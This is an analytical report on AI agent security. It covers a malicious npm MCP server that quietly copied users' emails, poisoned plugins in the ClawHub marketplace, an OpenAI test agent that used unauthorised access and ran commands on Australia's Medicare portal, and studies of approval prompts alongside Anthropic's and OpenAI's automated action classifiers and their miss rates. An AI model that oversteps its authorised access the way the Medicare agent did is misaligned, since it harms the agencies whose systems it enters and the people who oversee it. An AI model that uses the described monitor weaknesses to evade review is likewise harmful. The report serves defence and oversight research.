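Postmark, a company that delivers email for other businesses, maintains an MCP server that agents can use to send email. Its code is public on GitHub. Someone else copied the code and published it on npm under the same name, postmark-mcp.

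The copy became malicious in version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, gives the same version number, so the earlier versions were presumably harmless. ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* explains that the update included a line of code that added a hidden recipient to every email. The developer received password resets, invoices and internal memos.

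Koi, the security company that discovered the change, puts the package's downloads at 1,500 a week. This isn't the number of victims, because one user may download a package many times. The developer seemed trustworthy, with a real name and a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. Nobody had formally verified the package, but it would have passed the informal checks a careful user makes.

A signature from the developer would not have helped, because the same person published both the harmless and the malicious versions. Checking for a level 2 attestation might have exposed the copy from the start, since an impostor can't produce one that points to Postmark's repository, but only if the user knew the package should come from there.

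Several of the other limits would also have worked poorly against this attack. The added line was in the server's code, so a hash of the tool's definition would probably have stayed the same. A firewall that let the server contact only Postmark would not have blocked the hidden copy, which was part of an ordinary email sent through Postmark's own service. Waiting a week before installing updates would have been slightly too short, because the database entry appeared nine days after the release.

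Users who stayed on a version they had already examined were safe. For everyone else, the useful protection was a limit on who could receive the tool's mail. A company could send that mail through a relay, a program that checks each outgoing message, and set the relay to refuse hidden recipients. This check doesn't depend on who wrote the tool or whether it has changed.

### Malicious plugins in an agent marketplace

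OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people use as a personal assistant. Users can add plugins, called skills, from ClawHub, a public marketplace. According to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish there. This is a limited form of authentication, since it confirms only that the publisher has an account of that age.

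Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi, used an OpenClaw assistant to help audit all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace. SC Media reports that 341 (about 12%) were malicious and that 335 seemed to belong to one campaign. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* dates the discovery to 1 February 2026. By 5 February, researchers had linked 1,184 malicious packages to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677.

One skill posed as ClawHub's own tool for managing skills. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that the original disappeared from the marketplace on 3 February, but that a variant under a slightly different name was still available and had almost 100 installations.

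The skills could do so much harm because OpenClaw didn't separate a skill's privileges from the agent's. Unit 42 concludes that installing a malicious skill gave the skill complete control over the agent's identity, including any accounts the agent was logged in to. A weak check on plugins can therefore undermine another company's authentication. For example, an online shop that had correctly authenticated the agent would have accepted the skill's requests as the agent's own.

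Giving each skill its own permissions would have reduced the harm most. A skill that looks up cryptocurrency prices doesn't need access to saved passwords. ClawHub could also have limited how many skills a new account could upload. With a limit of three, for example, the attackers would have needed about 395 accounts instead of 12. They might still have opened that many, but so many accounts opened at once would have been easier to notice.

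### The OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. OpenAI intended the model to use published statistics. Drawing on the company's statement, Gibson (2026) reports in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* that the model had trouble finding the figures and took actions OpenAI had not authorised.

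The agent ended up in the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by the agency Services Australia. Documents tabled in parliament and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) give most of the sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI has documented the incident in a review of past training and testing |
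| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |

OpenAI wrote in its email that the model had used the portal's public interface to send commands to the server, which ran them. The model read internal files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

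How much of this was a break-in is disputed. Albanese said the agent had worked around repeated blocks on its requests. But *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that archived code from the website directed visitors to an address that required no login. Both could be true, since an open address can accept commands its designers never intended. When the article appeared in late September, neither side had released the agent's activity logs.

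### What identification would have changed

The portal could not have recognised the agent by a login, because the agent used a public interface without an account or password. The portal might have recognised OpenAI's network addresses or a name in the requests, but nobody outside can check this without the logs. Addresses are not always reliable either. OpenAI's agents fetched data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare through other companies' browsing and download services, so the institute's website would have received requests from those companies' addresses.

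If OpenAI had signed the agent's requests, as in Web Bot Auth, and the portal had checked the signatures, the portal could have identified the operator. It probably would still have let the agent in, because a public statistics service has little reason to refuse a research agent from a well-known company. A service following the handshake rule might have given the agent more access than an anonymous visitor gets.

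Identification could have helped the agency respond sooner. If staff had noticed a signed agent repeatedly sending requests that were refused, they could have blocked its key and called OpenAI that day. OpenAI's review was prompted by its July incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Once agency staff heard about that incident, they could also have searched their records for OpenAI's signature. Instead, the agency learned of the breach 83 days after it happened, from OpenAI's email.

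The same review found agents using credentials at two other Australian bodies. At the Victorian Agency for Health Information, the agents found an exposed access key and used it to query the reporting system. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, they used credentials that a public mapping tool supplies to every visitor's browser. Gibson reports that the system returned settings and operational logs as well as website data. A service that treats such a credential as a successful handshake grants privileges to anyone who has obtained it.

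Limits on either side would have helped more than identification. Services Australia could have kept internal files off a server that only needed to publish statistics. OpenAI could have given the model saved copies of public web pages, which would have been enough for a task about published figures. OpenAI has since added network restrictions, more monitoring, and controls that block live internet access. These measures work even if a website's operators don't know whose agent is using it.

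### Why incident reports can't give a failure rate

These incidents don't show how often verified peers cause harm, because nobody has counted the verified peers that behave well. Incident reports also leave out the attacks that a handshake prevents. Suppose attackers submit 100 malicious tools to a company, and its handshake rejects 95. The other five are verified, and each causes an incident. Someone who read only the incident reports would see the five failures but not the 95 attacks that the handshake stopped.

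Koi's audit of ClawHub gives a better estimate because it covered every skill on the marketplace. It found that 12% were malicious, but 335 of those skills came from one campaign, and without them the rate would have been about 0.2%. Unit 42 cites a separate estimate by the security company Bitdefender, which put the rate at about 17% among the skills it analysed from the marketplace's first few weeks. None of these figures would be a safe guess for another marketplace, or even for ClawHub a year later.

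The public record also depends on who looks for incidents and who discloses them. Koi called postmark-mcp the first malicious MCP server found in real use, but there may have been others that nobody had found. Security companies have a commercial reason to publicise such discoveries, while the company responsible for an agent may prefer to say little. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data, two of which it rated critical. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company did not discover or disclose those two until months after they happened.

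Even the basic facts reported about an incident may change. In its September email to Services Australia, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. In a statement published 18 days later, it listed credentials among what the model had retrieved.

### Identity as a means of accountability

Supporters of identity checks can reply that the checks are useful even when they fail to prevent harm. If people know who was responsible, they can find the cause, withdraw that party's access and seek compensation. Accountability could lower m, the number of malicious peers that turn up in the expected-loss formula, even if the fraction that pass the handshake stays the same.

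The incidents support this only in part. TanStack's attestations showed investigators which workflow the attackers had used, which helps when a project has many workflows, but the identity they recorded was the victim's. Unit 42 attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP and warns that others can now copy its methods because the worm's source code is public. The developer of postmark-mcp apparently used a real name, which didn't prevent the theft.

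Withdrawing access works best when a new identity is hard to get. After researchers traced the ClawHub skills to 12 accounts, the marketplace could remove everything those accounts had published, but a banned publisher needed only another week-old account to return. Deleting postmark-mcp from npm stopped new installations but did not remove existing copies. For TanStack, banning the project's identity would have blocked legitimate releases along with the malicious ones, so users needed a list of bad versions. Even these imperfect methods are better than USB authentication, which has no way to revoke a certificate.

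Compensation and punishment require a person or company that a court can reach. Australia could demand answers from OpenAI, whose chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in October. The government has since accepted 18 recommendations from an official review. One is to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026). Another suggests a criminal offence for a company that develops a harmful model and fails to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for not reporting cybersecurity incidents quickly.

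Knowing which company developed a model may not be enough to find out who used it. At the same parliamentary hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said that a review of hundreds of millions of transcripts had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems by its models. But Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that Orr couldn't say whether customers had used the models on those systems, because the company's policy is not to retain some data. A website would need a signature or login that identified the customer as well as the developer to trace such a customer.

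In the Medicare case, the evidence of who was responsible came from OpenAI itself. A developer that kept quiet might never have been identified. Signed requests would give websites their own evidence, but a developer that intends to hide its agents' mistakes is unlikely to sign voluntarily. A reporting law also relies on the developer's cooperation unless the regulator can learn of incidents another way.

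## How users respond to approval prompts and restricted modes

The owner of a phone on a slow charger can only wait, because phones have no setting that skips the charging handshake. When an agent reaches a default limit, its user can usually get past it. Most of the evidence on this subject comes from coding agents, which let the user approve the step. Many also have a setting that turns approvals off. Such a limit protects only people who leave it on and pay attention to what they approve.

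### Approval rates

In its manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In one week, Amazon's coding agent Kiro asked before 15.8% of its tool calls, and users approved 97.1% of the requests, according to Giri and Raina's *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (2026).

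Careful users could also produce these rates. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work. Many of those rejections probably have little to do with safety, but they suggest that people read a plan more closely than a request to run one command.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their diligence, so a better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who refuses it.

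### Planted dangers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used this result to argue for automated review. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so people working on their own projects may refuse dangerous commands more often.

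Other studies used a much higher share of unsafe requests:

- Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock.
- Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them malicious.
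- Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

| Study | Unsafe share of requests | Unsafe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 50% | 45% |
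| Yan, people who approved every action | 39% | 60% |
| Wauters | About 34% | About two-thirds |
| Anthropic | One request per session | 14% |

The studies define "unsafe" differently, so the last column isn't a ranking. Still, people seem to check much better when they expect to find something. Users of a real agent resemble Anthropic's testers more closely, because they may go weeks without seeing a dangerous request.

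Even the alert players in the game had trouble with commands that looked routine. The threat they missed most often was a command that runs a script stored in the project. They missed it 64.7% of the time, even though the history just above the prompt showed that the script would send data to an outside server. Players also refused many harmless commands, such as one that clears out old build files (45%).

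Approval prompts that give more context reduce unsafe approvals, but users take longer to decide. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only, but hidden text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into the file. The approval prompt shows a permitted tool, an approved recipient and an ordinary file name. Participants approved 55% of unsafe requests with a prompt like this. They approved 32.5% when they saw the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's steps, and 24.2% when the screen also summed up the combined effect in one statement, although the difference between the last two rates could be due to chance. The median decision took 33 seconds with the summary and 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt.

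Yan's participants who set rules in advance blocked about 40% of unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who decided on each action individually. The rules specified "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Participants picked "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 but saved little time once setup was included.

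### Android screens and dropped USB drives

This inattention predates agents. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few people paid attention to or understood the screens that listed an Android app's permissions before installation. Those screens appeared once per app and covered a known set of resources. An agent may ask for approval dozens of times a day, and Salerno and colleagues point out that each request can concern a command the agent has only just chosen. The user has to work out what the command does and whether it fits the task.

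People are no more cautious about hardware. In an experiment described by Tian and colleagues, Tischer and colleagues left USB drives where people would find them. People picked up 98% of the drives and opened files on 45%. In a 2006 security test, staff plugged 75% of the drives scattered near their workplace into company computers within three days.

Connecting a drive has since become somewhat safer, because Windows restricted the feature that ran programs from a drive automatically. Phones now ask before they share data over USB, although in the ChoiceJacking attack the charger answered the prompt itself. Installing a stranger's MCP server without a sandbox is still rather like plugging in a found drive before the Windows restriction, because the server's code runs immediately.

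### How users avoid the prompts

Experienced users of Claude Code turn approvals off more often than new users. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Part of the difference may arise because people who distrust the agent probably stop using it.

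Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to supervise the agent as it works instead of approving its actions beforehand. This is reasonable when version control can undo the agent's edits, but an interruption can't undo an email that has already been sent.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The share was 13.4% in Kiro's sample week. Other users keep the prompts but write rules that make them nearly useless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI let its coding agent, Codex, run any command that begins with "python". A Python script can do almost anything, so this rule effectively gives Codex full permission.

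*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the user had approved an action whose effect the prompt didn't make clear. The reports leave out sessions in which automatic approval did no harm, so they can't show how risky it is.

### Automated review

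Developers have responded by letting a second model answer most of the prompts. Claude Code's version, auto mode, sorts each action as follows:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user's own rules allow, except that auto mode suspends rules broad enough to permit almost any command.
2. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review and undo them.
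3. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, judges everything else. It starts with a quick yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking, and reasons at more length only about what that check flags.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or tool output. Output from a malicious tool therefore doesn't reach the classifier directly, though it can still mislead the agent. A separate check scans tool output for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

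In Anthropic's tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode's classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic said in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

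The August study suggests that few people do. Its 1,053 testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were shown, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports an outside evaluation in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks bypassed, so the models' own resistance accounted for nearly all of the protection.

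OpenAI's Auto-review runs only when Codex tries to act outside its sandbox. It correctly refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped and 99.3% of those involving prompt injection. But testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system to provide guarantees.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. A later release made it the built-in default on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A project's settings file can't turn on auto mode or bypass the permission checks. Otherwise, someone could share a malicious project that weakened those checks for everyone who opened it.

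### A day with 200 tool calls

Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls in one long session. At Kiro's rate, about 32 would need permission. Assume that these are the high-privilege actions, and that the other 168 read files, search, or edit inside the project. Assume also that 12 of the 32 come from unverified tools, and that each prompt takes 16 seconds to answer, the median for the ordinary prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues.

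One of those 12 calls is malicious. The last column applies the rates from Anthropic's testers, 17% for the first 50 prompts and 5% after that:

| Policy | Prompts | Time spent answering | Steps blocked automatically | Chance of stopping the malicious call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | 200 | 53 minutes | 0 | 8% |
| Ask only for high-privilege actions | 32 | 9 minutes | 0 | 17% |
| Block high-privilege actions from unverified tools | 0 | None | 12 | 100% |

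Asking the user every time takes six times as much of their attention as asking only about high-privilege actions, and is half as likely to stop the attack. A user who refuses 3% of requests would turn down six if asked every time and one if asked only about high-privilege actions.

Blocking works even when the user isn't paying attention, but 11 of the 12 blocked steps were legitimate. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions, Auto-review refused seven, and the agent found a safer way to continue after four of those refusals. At that rate, the agent would find a safer way to continue after about seven of the 12 blocks, leaving five steps for the user. If each takes five minutes by hand, they would take the user 25 minutes, compared with the 9 minutes spent on prompts under the second policy.

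The user's lost time rises quickly if more tools are unverified. By the earlier estimate, 83% of registered servers would fail a handshake requiring an OAuth login. If the same share of high-privilege calls came from such tools, the third policy would block about 27 steps and take up around an hour of the user's time. It would also allow a malicious call without a prompt if the call came from a verified tool, for instance because a poisoned description had misled the agent.

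A sandbox reduces approval prompts without blocking as much. In the Codex sample, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. At 200 calls a day, the rest would produce about 14 prompts a day. With Auto-review, only three of the 10,000 actions led to a user prompt, which would be about one every 17 days at the same rate.

### Whether users leave a restriction in place

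This evidence could mean that users defeat restrictive defaults. They approve nearly everything, write rules that allow any command, and turn approvals off more often the longer they use an agent. They would probably also work around a handshake rule that blocked 27 steps a day.

But most sessions in Claude Code and Kiro didn't start with permission checks off. Some of those users may never have looked for the setting, but that still lets whoever chooses the default decide how their sessions start. GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode that withholds the tools that can change anything. According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, about 17% of users enable it. Read-only mode might have prevented the theft that Willison described, because the agent needed to write to GitHub to expose the private code. Users had to turn this mode on themselves, so the figure doesn't measure how many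 would have turned it off if GitHub had made it the default.

On the other reading, people leave a default in place if the agent can still do most of its work. The maintainers describe developers of autonomous agents who object to confirmations as friction but accept the limits of a sandbox. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access. According to *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI follows a similar principle with its own staff, letting everyday low-risk actions run freely inside a bounded environment and stopping riskier ones for review.

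The second reading fits the evidence better, though nobody has tested it directly. A good test would be the share of users who have switched auto mode off since it became the default, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have published that figure.

Developers can also make it easier for users to keep a limit. Codex has separate settings for its sandbox and its approval prompts, so a user tired of prompts can turn them off and keep the sandbox. The agent can still make most of the 200 calls, and a step that needs more access fails until the user allows it. Even so, Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users switch to Full Access, which also removes the sandbox.
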